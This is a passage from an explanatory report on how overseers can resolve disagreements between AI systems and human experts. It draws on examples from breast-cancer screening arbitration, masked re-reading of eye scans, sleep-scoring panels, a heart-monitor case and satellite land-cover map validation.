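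An overseer should therefore choose a tie-breaker who is unlikely to share the first expert's blind spots, such as someone who trained elsewhere or uses a different method. The tie-breaker's skill matters even more. In the five data sets where the same people worked with and without AI, Berger and colleagues sorted them into three groups by unaided accuracy. People in the weakest group were 17 percentage points more accurate with a tie-breaker from the best group than with AI advice, but about one point less accurate with a tie-breaker from their own group than with AI advice. Since most cases don't need a tie-breaker, a hospital can reserve its best specialist for the ones that do.

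### Other orders of human and AI judgment

The same people and the same AI can produce quite different results depending on whether the people see the AI's answer from the start, after giving their own, or not at all. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements in four medical studies, covering knee scans, ECGs, spinal X-rays and videos from inside the digestive tract. The researchers measured how accurate people were when they saw the AI's answer, and simulated the hidden version by combining separate answers.

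| Percentage correct | Knee scans | ECGs | Spine X-rays | Digestive tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| Person sees the AI's answer from the start | 84 | 82 | not tested | not tested |
| Person answers, then sees the AI's answer | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| AI hidden, second person breaks ties | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |

The hidden version was the most accurate in three of the four studies, although its one-point lead on spine X-rays is too small to be meaningful. It did worse than the AI alone on ECGs, where people were right only 54% of the time. The formula gives 64% for people and an AI with these accuracies, close to the 63% observed and well below the AI's 70%.

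The formula also came close to the observed results for knee scans and spine X-rays. For the digestive tract, Cabitza and colleagues calculated 89% but observed 85%. Shared errors may explain the difference. People and the AI gave the same answer in 74% of these cases, compared with the 68% or so expected if their errors had been independent.

The ECG readers who saw the AI's answer from the start reached 82%, far better than either the readers or the AI alone. This result is hard to interpret because they were a different group from those who answered first, and the test had only 20 ECGs. The knee study is more informative because the same 14 radiologists worked both ways. They were right 84% of the time when they saw the AI's answer from the start, but only 77% when they had to answer first, barely better than without AI. Having to answer first may lead people to use the AI's advice less.

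### Arbitrators who see both opinions

In British breast screening, further readers arbitrate when the two who read a mammogram disagree about recalling the woman for more tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied what happens when an AI replaces the second reader, using the same Google system that Kelly and colleagues tested.

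The researchers selected past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres, and kept 45,602 after exclusions. They compared two workflows for each woman. One used the original decisions of two human readers, and the other combined the first reader's decision with the AI's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. At one centre these were only the disagreements, while the other also sent cases to arbitration when both readers wanted a recall.

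Each pair first looked at the woman's current mammogram and any earlier one. They then saw the previous opinions, including boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, and reached a joint decision. The reference standard was whether the woman was diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of the screening. This long follow-up let the researchers count cancers the original screening had missed.

| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
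|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Detected: cancers found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Detected: cancers that surfaced between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Detected: cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The figures before arbitration count a cancer as detected if either reader wanted to recall the woman. (The 100% is true by definition, because these are the cancers that the original human readers found.)

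Arbitration removed most of the false alarms. In the workflow with the AI, specificity rose from 88.2% to 96.8%, so about 3,900 fewer healthy women would have been called back. But it also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Of the 136 cancers that surfaced between screenings, the first reader and the AI had flagged 44, and the two human readers had flagged 21. After arbitration, those counts fell to 12 and 8.

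Overall, the two workflows performed about equally well. The one with the AI detected 49.2% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months and the one with two humans detected 48.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Across all cases in the AI workflow, arbitration discarded about one detected cancer for every 33 healthy women it spared further tests. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how one weighs a delayed diagnosis against unnecessary tests.

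### The 93 overruled cancers

The arbitrating pairs overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had recommended recalling a woman who had cancer. Of these cancers, 28 were found between screenings and 52 at the next screening. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the study, says that the pairs "mistakenly overruled" the AI and recommends further research on building experts' trust and on making the AI's results easier to explain.

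The AI's boxes show that it had found only some of the 93 cancers that humans dismissed. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the cases. Of these, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36, the cancer and at least one other area in 20, one of several cancers in four, and only the cancer in 24.

A panel that rejects a box around healthy tissue has judged the box correctly, even if the woman has a cancer elsewhere. Recalling her might still have led to the diagnosis, because the extra tests might have covered the right area, but trusting the AI more would have meant trusting 36 wrong marks. The remaining cases are better evidence of human failure, especially the 24 in which the AI marked only the cancer.

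False boxes may have contributed, because a panel that has just dismissed one box as harmless may be quicker to dismiss the next. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

Earlier mammograms may also have misled the panels. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, but for only 51% of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI workflow. The AI didn't use earlier images, so the panels had information that it lacked. An area that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, but some slow-growing cancers also change little. Still, where earlier images existed, readers said the images had affected their decision about as often in the 93 cases (66%) as overall (60%), so the images are at most part of the explanation.

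The panels also overruled the AI correctly in 2,307 cases. Of all their overrulings, 96% were right, but this is less impressive than it sounds because few women have cancer. About 3.9% of the women whose AI flag a panel overruled were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, more than twice the 1.6% rate among all women in the study.

A yes-or-no arbitration wastes that information. An overseer could use some of it by offering these women their next screening earlier, even if their mammograms don't justify a recall now. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up for certain groups as a possible use of the AI, but they didn't test it.

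The study didn't test arbitrators who couldn't see the AI's answer, so it can't show directly whether they would have caught more cancers. The original readings make this doubtful. The two human readers worked without AI and together flagged only 15.4% of the cancers that surfaced between screenings. An independent tie-breaker would probably have missed most of them too, and would have had no AI-drawn box to prompt a second look.

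### Showing the AI's answer after the humans have decided

A screening service can also hide the AI's answer during the normal procedure and reveal it only if the AI flagged something the humans did not. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI project in Aberdeen, which did this with real patients. The service screened 10,889 women with two human readers and, where necessary, arbitration. If the humans decided against a recall but the AI had recommended one, readers saw the AI's marks and looked again.

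The AI raised 1,345 of these extra flags. Readers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 of them had cancer. Normal reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised the total by about 10%. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, where the panel had decided against recall. Readers apparently reversed those decisions because they saw the AI's marks.

Readers dismissed the other 1,290 flags. In 54% of these, they had compared the marked area with earlier mammograms and found no notable change. In another 30% the area looked benign, and in 7% it was calcium in a blood vessel. The rest were mostly scars or areas that doctors had already investigated.

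Readers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the flags, and recalled fewer than 1% of those women. They recalled about 17% when the review took between one and two minutes. Suspicious images take longer to examine, so this doesn't prove that slower reviews would find more cancers. But readers found three of the 11 cancers in the quickest reviews, so a brief review was sometimes enough once the reader knew where to look.

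De Vries and colleagues don't yet have three years of follow-up, so nobody knows how many of the dismissed flags were cancers. The London results suggest some were. "No change since last time" is a good reason to dismiss a flag only if few of the women whose flags were dismissed for that reason later develop cancer in the marked area. The follow-up could show how many do.

A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), found a similar benefit, but with a larger increase in recalls. It followed 15,356 women whose two readers worked without seeing the AI's result. A panel of three, who could see that result, then discussed every case that either reader or the AI had flagged as suspicious. The AI increased the number of cases for discussion from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of recalls from 689 to 838. This helped detect 10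 cancers beyond the 105 that human readers had flagged.

The German panel recalled about 17% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 4% in Aberdeen. The detection rates were closer, at one cancer per 86 extra flags in Germany and one per 122 in Aberdeen. The two studies used different AI systems and thresholds, so the gap in recall rates doesn't show that one panel was more willing than the other to accept the AI's flags.

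In both studies the AI could add a finding but couldn't cancel one. This mattered in Germany, where the AI failed to flag 13 of the 115 cancers. Four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that if the AI had replaced one of the readers, as in the London study, the service would have missed about five of the cancers it found with two readers and the AI.

### Who does the extra work

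Replacing a reader with an AI moves work to the arbitrators. In London, it cut first and second readings by 46%, after allowing for women whose images the AI couldn't process. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% to 44%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a normal reading.

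*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies covering about a million screenings. When an AI replaced one of two readers, cancer detection stayed about the same, but arbitrations rose by as much as 305%, though they fell by 21% in one Swedish study. Much of the difference depends on the AI's threshold, since a program that flags more women will disagree with the human reader more often.

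Sossavi and colleagues warn that most of these studies only simulated arbitration, often by reusing the decisions of past panels. Those panels had never seen the AI's marks, so the marks couldn't persuade or distract them. A large increase in disputes could also change how arbitrators work. In the London study, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrated cases involved healthy women, and arbitrators who see mostly false alarms may come to expect them.

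### When to hide the AI's answer and when to show it

Hiding the AI's answer works best when a second person can answer the same question from the same evidence about as well as the AI can. With knee scans and skin lesions, for example, the tie-breaker can examine the whole image, and the AI's verdict without an explanation would add little that the tie-breaker could check. An overseer who has no record of the AI's past accuracy has another reason to hide its answer, because two people agreeing independently is a safeguard against a bad system.

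Hiding the AI's finding from the arbitrator works badly if people rarely find such things without help, as with cancers that surfaced between screenings or brief episodes in a long recording. The arbitrator then needs to know where the AI looked. The AI's mark should be specific enough to test, such as a single box or the start and end of an episode, and the arbitrator should also have any information that the AI lacked.

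If there is time for both, it is usually safest for experts to commit to an answer without the AI, and for other experts to see the AI's evidence when they review any conflict, as in Aberdeen and Germany. This keeps the first judgments independent and still lets the AI's finding change the outcome. The person who made the first judgment shouldn't also settle the dispute, because people who have already answered tend to keep their answer.

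When the AI is much more accurate than the available experts, neither design is likely to improve on its answers. The overseer may still want a human to approve the decision, but for reasons of responsibility rather than accuracy.

In the heart monitor case, an independent tie-breaker could make things worse. Suppose the family doctor sends the patient to a second cardiologist, who is not told of the dispute, takes another ten-second ECG and finds a normal rhythm. Two experts now disagree with the AI, so a majority vote would reject its report. But the second normal ECG lowers the probability of fibrillation only from about 81% to 80%, so the vote would be wrong for four out of five such patients. The second cardiologist only repeated the first one's brief inspection and saw none of the evidence behind the AI's report. The family doctor should send the second cardiologist the recorded strips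 from the episodes that the AI flagged, along with the first cardiologist's note about the electrode if there is one.

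## Masked re-examination to find the cause of a disagreement

An arbitrator can settle a dispute without finding its cause, but the cause often determines what the overseer should do next. If the electrode was loose, the family doctor needs a new recording, but if the AI misread a clean signal, a new recording may not help because the AI may misread it in the same way. One way to find the cause is a *masked re-reading*, a new assessment by someone who doesn't know the earlier judges' conclusions.

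### Seventy-two disputed eye scans

Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, studied neovascular AMD, an eye disease in which abnormal blood vessels leak under the retina. Doctors treat it with repeated injections into the eye, and after each scan they decide whether to inject again or wait. At a German hospital, retina specialists had made this decision for 429 scans, using earlier scans, eyesight measurements and the patient's notes. The AI had only the current scan. It scored each scan from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant an injection. The roles were the reverse of those in the heart monitor case, with the AI having the brief view and the doctors the long record.

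The AI and the specialists agreed on 357 scans and disagreed on 72. In 39 of the disagreements only the specialists recommended an injection, and in the other 33 only the AI did.

Three senior specialists re-read all 72 disputed cases without knowing the AI's output or the original decision. They judged the current scan alone, then with earlier scans, and then with the full record. They settled any differences in conference, and their verdict on the full record became the reference standard. It matched the original decision in 60 cases and the AI's output in 12.

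| Cause the seniors identified | Scans |
|---|---|
| AI missed or misjudged a visible sign | 27 |
| Poor image | 12 |
| Judgment required earlier scans | 6 |
| Judgment required the patient's history | 1 |
| Reason unrelated to how active the disease looked | 17 |

(The last row includes three scans on which the AI's recommendation matched the seniors' verdict, so the AI's errors in the table add up to 60.)

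Most of the 27 misjudged signs were small pockets of fluid in or under the retina, which the AI tended to underrate. The 17 scans in the last row include some from patients who had refused treatment and some of eyes with very poor vision. The AI may have been right that the disease was active in some of these eyes, even though an injection was the wrong decision.

Many of the disputes were borderline. After slightly adjusting the AI's threshold, the researchers counted 61 errors. Of these, 36 involved scores between 33 and 64, a range in which the researchers estimated the chance of an injection at 20% to 80%.

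One of the three seniors appears to have co-authored an earlier abstract on the AI's development. Masking reduces this concern, since a grader can't favour the AI's answer without knowing which one it is.

### Adding information in stages

Re-reading in stages helps separate missing data from misreading. If the seniors would wait after seeing only the current scan, but choose to inject once they see that last month's scan was dry, the AI lacked a fact it needed. If they choose to inject from the current scan alone, the AI had the evidence and misjudged it. If they still disagree with each other after seeing everything, the evidence supports more than one interpretation, or they have different thresholds for treatment.

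Only seven disputes depended on earlier scans or history, although Rothaus and colleagues stress that the AI worked without context. Another 27 depended on signs visible in the current scan. Giving the AI the patient's earlier scans would therefore have fixed fewer of its errors than making it better at recognising fluid.

A lasting split between experts also affects how to interpret an AI's disagreement with them. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* (2026), language models rated how ill patients in written cases were before an operation. Most of their disagreements with the anaesthetists' most common answer were on cases that had also divided the anaesthetists. An AI judged wrong on such a case may only have agreed with the minority.

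The order of the stages matters too. In linear sequential unmasking, a forensic procedure, an examiner studies the crime scene evidence before seeing anything about the suspect. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) links the FBI's move towards this approach to its mistaken identification of a man named Mayfield, in which an official review found circular reasoning. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) recommends starting with the information that is most objective and relevant and least likely to bias the examiner.

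Showing the evidence in stages may also improve accuracy. *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment* reports four studies in which most people judged more accurately when they received the same cues one at a time instead of all together. The benefit disappeared when they had to start with a clearly weak cue. In the heart monitor case, the normal ten-second ECG is a weak cue, so a new reader should see it late.

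A changed verdict doesn't always mean the new information caused the change. Clinical notes may reveal what the treating doctor thought, which undoes the masking. Readers also change their minds about identical images, as the radiologists did when they rated the same mammograms twice. An overseer can estimate how often this happens by showing readers some cases again with nothing added.

Masking may make little difference when disputes are rare. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared screening results for about 1.1 million women according to whether the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Sensitivity was 82.4% when the decision was hidden and 82.6% when it was visible. Specificity was 0.2 percentage points higher with masking. But this was routine screening, where two readers agree on most mammograms. Someone who knows that a senior colleague and an AI disagree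 about a case has more reason to take sides.

### Why agreed cases need checking too

Re-reading only the disputed cases can't reveal errors that both judges made. Guidance from 2007 by the FDA, the American medical regulator, gives an example of two tests for the same condition. The tests agree on 211 of 220 people, but both are wrong about seven of those 211. They disagree on the other nine people, and the new test is right about eight of them. A researcher who checks only those nine and assumes that the other 211 results are correct will conclude that the new test detects 45 of 46 cases, or 98%, when it actually detects 44 of 51, or 86%.

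This method can also only make the new test look better, because any dispute may be resolved in its favour but no agreed case can be counted against it. The FDA notes that even a coin toss would raise the apparent agreement. If the seniors in the eye study had tossed a coin for each of the 72 disputes, the AI would have been judged right in about 36 of them, and its apparent accuracy would have risen from 83% to 92%.

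Rothaus and colleagues partly guarded against this by having the seniors also re-read 25 agreed cases, and the seniors changed one decision. If the 25 were a random sample, about 4% of the 357 agreed decisions were wrong. That is roughly 14, more than the 12 original decisions the seniors reversed among the disputes. But with only one error in 25, the estimate is weak, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 20%, or from 3 to 70 wrong decisions.

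The same problem affects the search for causes. The researchers removed the 19 scans with poor images or missing context to see how well the AI did with adequate information, and its accuracy rose from 88.6% to 92.9%. But the AI had misjudged all 19, so removing them was bound to raise its accuracy. Other poor images that the AI judged correctly probably stayed in. To measure how much poor images matter, researchers would also have to grade the image quality of scans that had no disagreement.

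Researchers still often don't re-examine the agreed cases. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (2026) describes a study in Wales that accepted the pathologist's diagnosis whenever the AI agreed, and re-examined only the disputed cases, without masking. Having at least two experts review a disputed biopsy is good for the patient, but the resulting labels will make the AI look more accurate than it is. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) describes a more careful approach. Its researchers ran a third test on 86 disputed results, and it matched the new test in 55. They reported this without changing any result, because they had not run the third test on the agreed samples.

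### Letting later events decide

Sometimes the overseer can wait and see who was right. Pareja-Ríos, Ceruso and colleagues (2022), in *A New Deep Learning Algorithm with Activation Mapping for Diabetic Retinopathy*, did this with ten years of records from a screening programme in Spain's Canary Islands for eye damage caused by diabetes. Family doctors looked at photographs of the retina, sent abnormal or doubtful ones to an ophthalmologist, and told the other patients to return in one or two years.

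The researchers later ran an AI on 149,987 visits that family doctors had cleared. It reported disease in 15,107 of them, from 11,824 patients. Of these patients, 6,578 came back for another screening, 2,798 eventually had an ophthalmologist's assessment, and 1,258 turned out to have the disease.

| Patients included | Number | Share with confirmed disease |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a dispute | 11,824 | 11% |
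| Those screened again | 6,578 | 19% |
| Those an ophthalmologist assessed | 2,798 | 45% |

None of these percentages is a fair estimate of how often the AI was right. The 11% was calculated by counting everyone without a later diagnosis as healthy, including the 5,246 patients with no later screening on record, which biases it downward. The 45% is biased upward because patients reached an ophthalmologist only if a family doctor had become suspicious or unsure.

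To get a better estimate, another ophthalmologist re-read a random sample of 262 disputed patients under double-blind conditions. This reader found diabetic eye disease in 36%, a different eye disease in 34%, and neither in 30%. If the sample is representative, about 4,200 of the disputed patients already had diabetic eye disease, more than three times the number that later examinations confirmed. The AI misdiagnosed the 34% with another disease, but a referral might have helped them anyway.

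Later diagnoses can also overstate the AI's accuracy, since a patient who has the disease in 2015 may have been healthy when the AI flagged them in 2012. Pareja-Ríos and colleagues therefore had an ophthalmologist re-read the first flagged photograph for 222 of the 1,258 patients with a confirmed diagnosis. Diabetic eye disease was already visible in 68% of them. Pareja-Ríos and colleagues credit the AI with early detection in all 1,258 patients, but applying the 68% to the whole group gives about 860.

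These re-readings had their own weaknesses. Each relied on one ophthalmologist's judgment, and ophthalmologists disagree with each other. In a sample of cases where the AI found no disease but an ophthalmologist had recorded mild disease, a second ophthalmologist confirmed the disease in only 69%. The researchers learned part of the reason by talking to the programme's ophthalmologists, some of whom may have recorded mild disease in healthy patients so that those patients would return in one year instead of two. Re-reading the photographs could not have revealed this. The researchers also didn't re-read photographs from any of the 134,880 visits where the AI and the family doctor agreed that the patient was healthy.

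Knowing how a case turned out can bias the person who re-reads it. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) cites a pilot study in which reviewers of mammograms taken before a cancer diagnosis were more likely to see signs of cancer if they knew that one had followed. A review described in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* addressed this bias in two stages. Five radiologists first read 110 pre-diagnosis examinations without knowing the outcome. They closed the 53 cases that all five had cleared, accepting that the cancer had not been visible. They then discussed the other 57 using the later images and tissue results.

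### Discussion that records its reasons

When masked readers still disagree, they can exchange reasons. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, tested a way to do this with 36 sleep technologists in 12 panels of three. Each panel scored one patient's overnight recording of brain waves and other signals, assigning every 30-second window to one of five stages of wakefulness or sleep. The experts first worked alone, and across the 12 panels they disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows.

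The experts then took turns reviewing the disputed windows. Each saw the others' answers and reasons before giving a new answer, and had to cite at least one rule from the scoring guidelines and rate how well the evidence met it. After each expert had taken one turn, the panels had resolved 2,876 disputes (63%), leaving 1,667.

Requiring a rule helps locate the point of disagreement. *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (2019), an earlier paper by the team, gives an example in which one expert scores a window as wakefulness because a rhythm called alpha is absent and the patient is probably blinking. Another scores it as light sleep because slower activity has replaced the alpha rhythm. They agree that the rhythm has gone, so they can concentrate on the blinks.

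Disputes about whether a particular feature was present were the hardest to resolve, especially when the feature was slow waves, a sign of deep sleep. If only some members of a panel cited slow waves, the odds that the dispute would persist were more than 150 times as high. This figure exaggerates the effect, because experts who settle on different sleep stages will cite different rules and therefore different features. Disputes also persisted more often when panel members had different levels of experience or used different signal filters. The finding about experience is tentative because there were only 12 panels.

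Some disputes may have persisted because the expert who went first did not get another turn to respond to the other two. In a pilot meeting, experts sometimes settled other disputes as soon as someone changed the display settings.

In that pilot, three technologists also discussed disputed windows in a hospital room, and the researchers noticed a bias towards the most dominant members and those who seemed most expert. A video call didn't remove the bias. For the main study, Schaekermann and colleagues therefore used written comments and pseudonyms, and hid everyone's background. This is a sensible remedy, but they observed the problem in only one group and didn't compare anonymous panels with named ones.

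Anonymous discussion can resolve most disagreements quickly. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate groups of radiologists assess 1,100 chest X-rays in panels of three. Two rounds of anonymous comments resolved 88% of disagreements, and a majority vote settled the rest. The outcome of the discussion depended on what had caused the disagreement. Readers had often overlooked a broken rib and accepted it once a colleague pointed it out, but they disagreed about how much fluid in the lungs was enough to count.

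A panel can agree and still be wrong. Duggan and colleagues show an X-ray that two groups each discussed for a possible collapsed lung, reaching opposite conclusions. For small lumps in the lung, the two groups agreed with each other slightly less after discussion than under a simple majority vote. An overseer should therefore keep the original answers and the reasons for any change, because a panel that agreed after noticing a P wave it had missed deserves more trust than one whose members merely gave in to the others.

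### A worked procedure for the heart monitor case

These methods combine into a procedure for the family doctor who has an AI report of atrial fibrillation and a cardiologist's letter rejecting it. Nobody has tested this exact sequence, and the numbers of strips and rounds are reasonable choices rather than established standards.

| Step | Who | Information shown | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
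| 1. Compare the claims | Family doctor and first cardiologist | Both reports, with the dates and lengths of the episodes | The cardiologist's only objection was the normal ECG, and they withdraw it |
| 2. Check the recording | A technician who hasn't seen either conclusion | Patient and device details, signal quality hour by hour | The recording belongs to someone else, or was unreadable throughout the flagged periods: go to step 6 |
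| 3. Masked reading | Two new cardiologists, working separately | Ten flagged strips and ten random unflagged ones, mixed and unlabelled | Both see clear fibrillation of at least 30 seconds in the same flagged strip |
| 4. Staged information | The same two | The signal around each strip, then the electrode's condition, then the ECG and history | They agree, and name the item that settled it |
| 5. Written discussion | The same two and a third, under pseudonyms | Each other's answers and the features they rely on | All three agree, or two rounds have passed |
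| 6. New recording | Family doctor orders it; a cardiologist unaware of the dispute reads it | Two more weeks of signal from new electrodes | Fibrillation appears, or the two weeks end |

The first step is quick and may show that there was no real conflict. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (2026), a senior specialist classified disagreements about patient records, and one category was for answers that differed only in wording. If the cardiologist withdraws the objection, the family doctor has an ordinary AI report, which still needs the usual confirmation before treatment.

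In step 2, the technician should check which flagged episodes were recorded during poor contact, because the loose electrode can explain only those.

The unflagged strips in step 3 keep the readers from assuming that every strip is suspicious. They also help check the readers' judgment, since someone who sees fibrillation in half of them is probably too quick to diagnose it. If both readers reject all ten flagged strips, they should still continue to step 4, because the surrounding signal may show a P wave or an irregular rhythm more clearly.

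If step 5 ends in a split, the family doctor should record the split instead of taking a vote. When three cardiologists disagree about whether a faint bump is a P wave, the recording is not clear enough to settle the question, and a cleaner signal is likely to help more than a fourth opinion on the same strips.

The new recording may not settle the original dispute either. Suppose the doctor now thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient has paroxysmal fibrillation, and suppose two more weeks of recording would show an episode in 60% of patients who have it. A second recording without an episode would lower the probability only to 29%. If fibrillation appears, the patient has the disorder, but the AI may still have been wrong about the first recording.

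A hospital that uses this procedure regularly should also send some agreed cases through steps 2 and 3, without telling the readers which they are. It might choose 50 at random from 1,000 recordings on which the AI and the cardiologist agreed. If the readers find no errors in those 50, the true rate of shared errors is probably below 6%, but up to 60 of the 1,000 recordings could still have been misread.

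## Satellite records against field visits and human interpreters

A program that maps land from satellite images labels millions of pixels, too many for anyone to re-examine every dispute as the family doctor can. Remote-sensing specialists instead check a random sample of places and use the results to judge the whole map. Their methods are useful to any overseer whose reference standard is a human judgment. Farm-payment agencies and methane researchers also have to resolve disputes about a single field or gas site.

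### A random sample, labelled without the map

In *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (latest version November 2025), Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues set out current practice for the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), which coordinates many countries' satellite programmes. They regard an unchecked map as an untested hypothesis. The mapping program's own confidence scores can't replace a check, because they show only where the program struggles to separate the classes in its training data.

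Suppose a map shows 1% of a region as cleared forest. A simple random sample of 1,000 points would put only about ten points in the cleared area, so assessors often sample the rare class more heavily, with say 500 points from the mapped clearings and 500 from everywhere else. They can use the map to choose points this way as long as they weight the results by area afterwards.

Suppose a satellite map marks 1% of a region as cleared, and interpreters check 500 random points inside the mapped clearings and 500 outside them. If they confirm clearing at 450 of the points inside and find it at 10 of the points outside, clearing covers 0.9% plus 1.98% of the region, or about 2.9%. The map therefore shows only 31% of the cleared land. The ten missed points have a large effect because each represents 99 times as much land as a point inside the mapped clearings.

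The interpreters who label the points should not know what the map shows there, and ideally they work for a different organisation from the people who made the map. They need either better evidence than the program had, such as sharper images or a field visit, or a more accurate way of reading the same images.

Written rules, fixed before the work starts, define each class and how to handle doubtful cases. For example, if "forest" means at least 70% tree cover, interpreters need a procedure for estimating cover in pixels close to 70%. Some conflicts come entirely from the definition. When a forestry company fells trees and intends to replant, a program that reports clearing and a forester who reports forest can both be right, because the tree cover has gone but the land is still used as forest.

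### A second look with the map in view

The CEOS protocol allows one exception to hiding the map from interpreters. If a map is shifted by one pixel, a point on a lake shore may be land on the map and water in the reference image, even though the map shows the lake correctly. Interpreters can therefore also record an alternative label for what lies close to the point. If the alternative matches the map, they look at the point again with the map displayed and decide whether the map has the wrong position or the wrong class. Tyukavina and colleagues advise against displaying the map for any other purpose.

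The FDA's warning about re-examining only disputed results applies to this second look, which mostly reopens points where the map seemed wrong. Some answers that change in the map's favour will reflect genuine shifts in position, but interpreters may change others because the map's label looks plausible once they have seen it. Assessors should therefore publish the map's accuracy both with and without the second look.

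Reference labels that share a map's errors can even lead to competing maps being ranked in the wrong order. Tyukavina and colleagues describe simulations by Radoux and Bogaert with maps that were between 80% and 93% accurate. In each set of reference labels, half the errors matched those of one map, and that map ranked first even though the maps' true accuracies differed by up to 13 percentage points.

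### How often trained interpreters agree

The US Geological Survey checks its national land-cover maps against a large sample of pixels that people label by hand. *Quality control and assessment of interpreter consistency of annual land cover reference data* (Pengra, Stehman and colleagues, 2020) covers the first 11,900 pixels, each 30 metres square. Interpreters used satellite images and aerial photographs to label each pixel for every year from 1984 to 2016. For 2,952 randomly chosen pixels, a second interpreter repeated the work independently.

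The two interpreters gave the same label 88% of the time, but agreement varied greatly between classes.

| Class | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Water | 94% |
| Cropland | 91% |
| Tree cover | 90% |
| Grass or shrub | 89% |
| Developed land | 82% |
| Wetland | 74% |
| Barren land | 56% |
| Disturbed land | 46% |

When one interpreter labelled a pixel as disturbed, for example by fire or logging, the other agreed less than half the time. Disagreement was easy because interpreters had to record a disturbance that touched any part of the pixel and assign it to the right year.

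Pengra and colleagues had second labels for another 4,147 pixels, which they had chosen to investigate difficult classes and regions. They left these out of the agreement figures because including them would have understated the interpreters' consistency on ordinary pixels.

The interpreters' 88% agreement doesn't directly measure their accuracy. If their errors were independent, and two wrong interpreters almost never chose the same class, each would be right about 94% of the time. Shared mistakes would make their accuracy lower.

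After each batch, interpreters saw how their labels compared with their colleagues'. One had labelled 98 yearly observations as wetland, while colleagues had labelled 269 that way. Overall agreement changed little over the twelve batches, but agreement on disturbed land rose from 34% in the first to 51% in the last. This suggests that the feedback helped interpreters apply the rules consistently. It doesn't prove that they became more accurate, because they could all learn the same mistake from such feedback.

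### Settling a split between interpreters

A majority vote is the simplest way to settle a disagreement. If three interpreters are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. The gain shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes.

In a consensus meeting, interpreters label every point separately and then discuss the ones they disagree on. They can look for more images or ask someone who knows the region, so a meeting, unlike a vote, can add evidence. Makers of several global maps have used this method. Its weakness is that a confident colleague can persuade the others even when wrong, a risk also seen in the sleep technologists' discussions.

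Pengra and colleagues considered a full consensus review impractical for a sample as large as theirs. Instead, three senior interpreters reviewed the pixels whose duplicate labels differed too much. For each pixel, one of them chose the better set of labels or corrected it. This is quicker than a meeting, but a senior interpreter's misconceptions then enter the reference standard, and no colleague can outvote that interpreter.

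There is little evidence on which method is most accurate. Xing, Stehman and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Simple Averaging and Latent Class Modeling to Estimate the Area*, point out that consensus meetings and senior interpreters are hard to compare objectively with other methods because the results depend on who takes part. A majority vote is reasonable when interpreters' errors are likely to differ, and a meeting is reasonable when more evidence could settle the point.

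Discarding the disputed points is worse than any of these. Pengra and colleagues describe a 1999 assessment of a global map in which three experts labelled each point. A point counted as correct if at least two of the labels matched the map. If fewer than two matched and the experts also disagreed with each other, the researchers dropped the point. This removed about half of the map's apparent errors. If a map is right at 70 points and wrong at 30, dropping 15 of the errors would raise its measured accuracy from 70% to 82%.

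Disagreement between interpreters also makes the final area estimates less certain. In *Incorporating interpreter variability into estimation of the total variance of land cover area estimates*, Stehman, Mousoupetros and colleagues (2022) found that the standard formula, which ignores this disagreement, understated the variance by 3% for cropland and 33% for grass and shrub. Correcting the variance for grass and shrub would make its confidence interval about 22% wider.

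### Why small labelling errors inflate rare classes

Pengra and colleagues cite an example that the geographer Giles Foody published in 2013. In it, the reference labels were more than 90% accurate, yet they made a class appear nearly six times as common as it was.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sample points are truly cleared forest, and interpreters label 95% of cleared points and 95% of intact points correctly. They find 95 of the 100 clearings, but they also label 495 of the 9,900 intact points as cleared. The total is 590, so a class that covers 1% of the land seems to cover 5.9%. In general:

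**apparent share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)**

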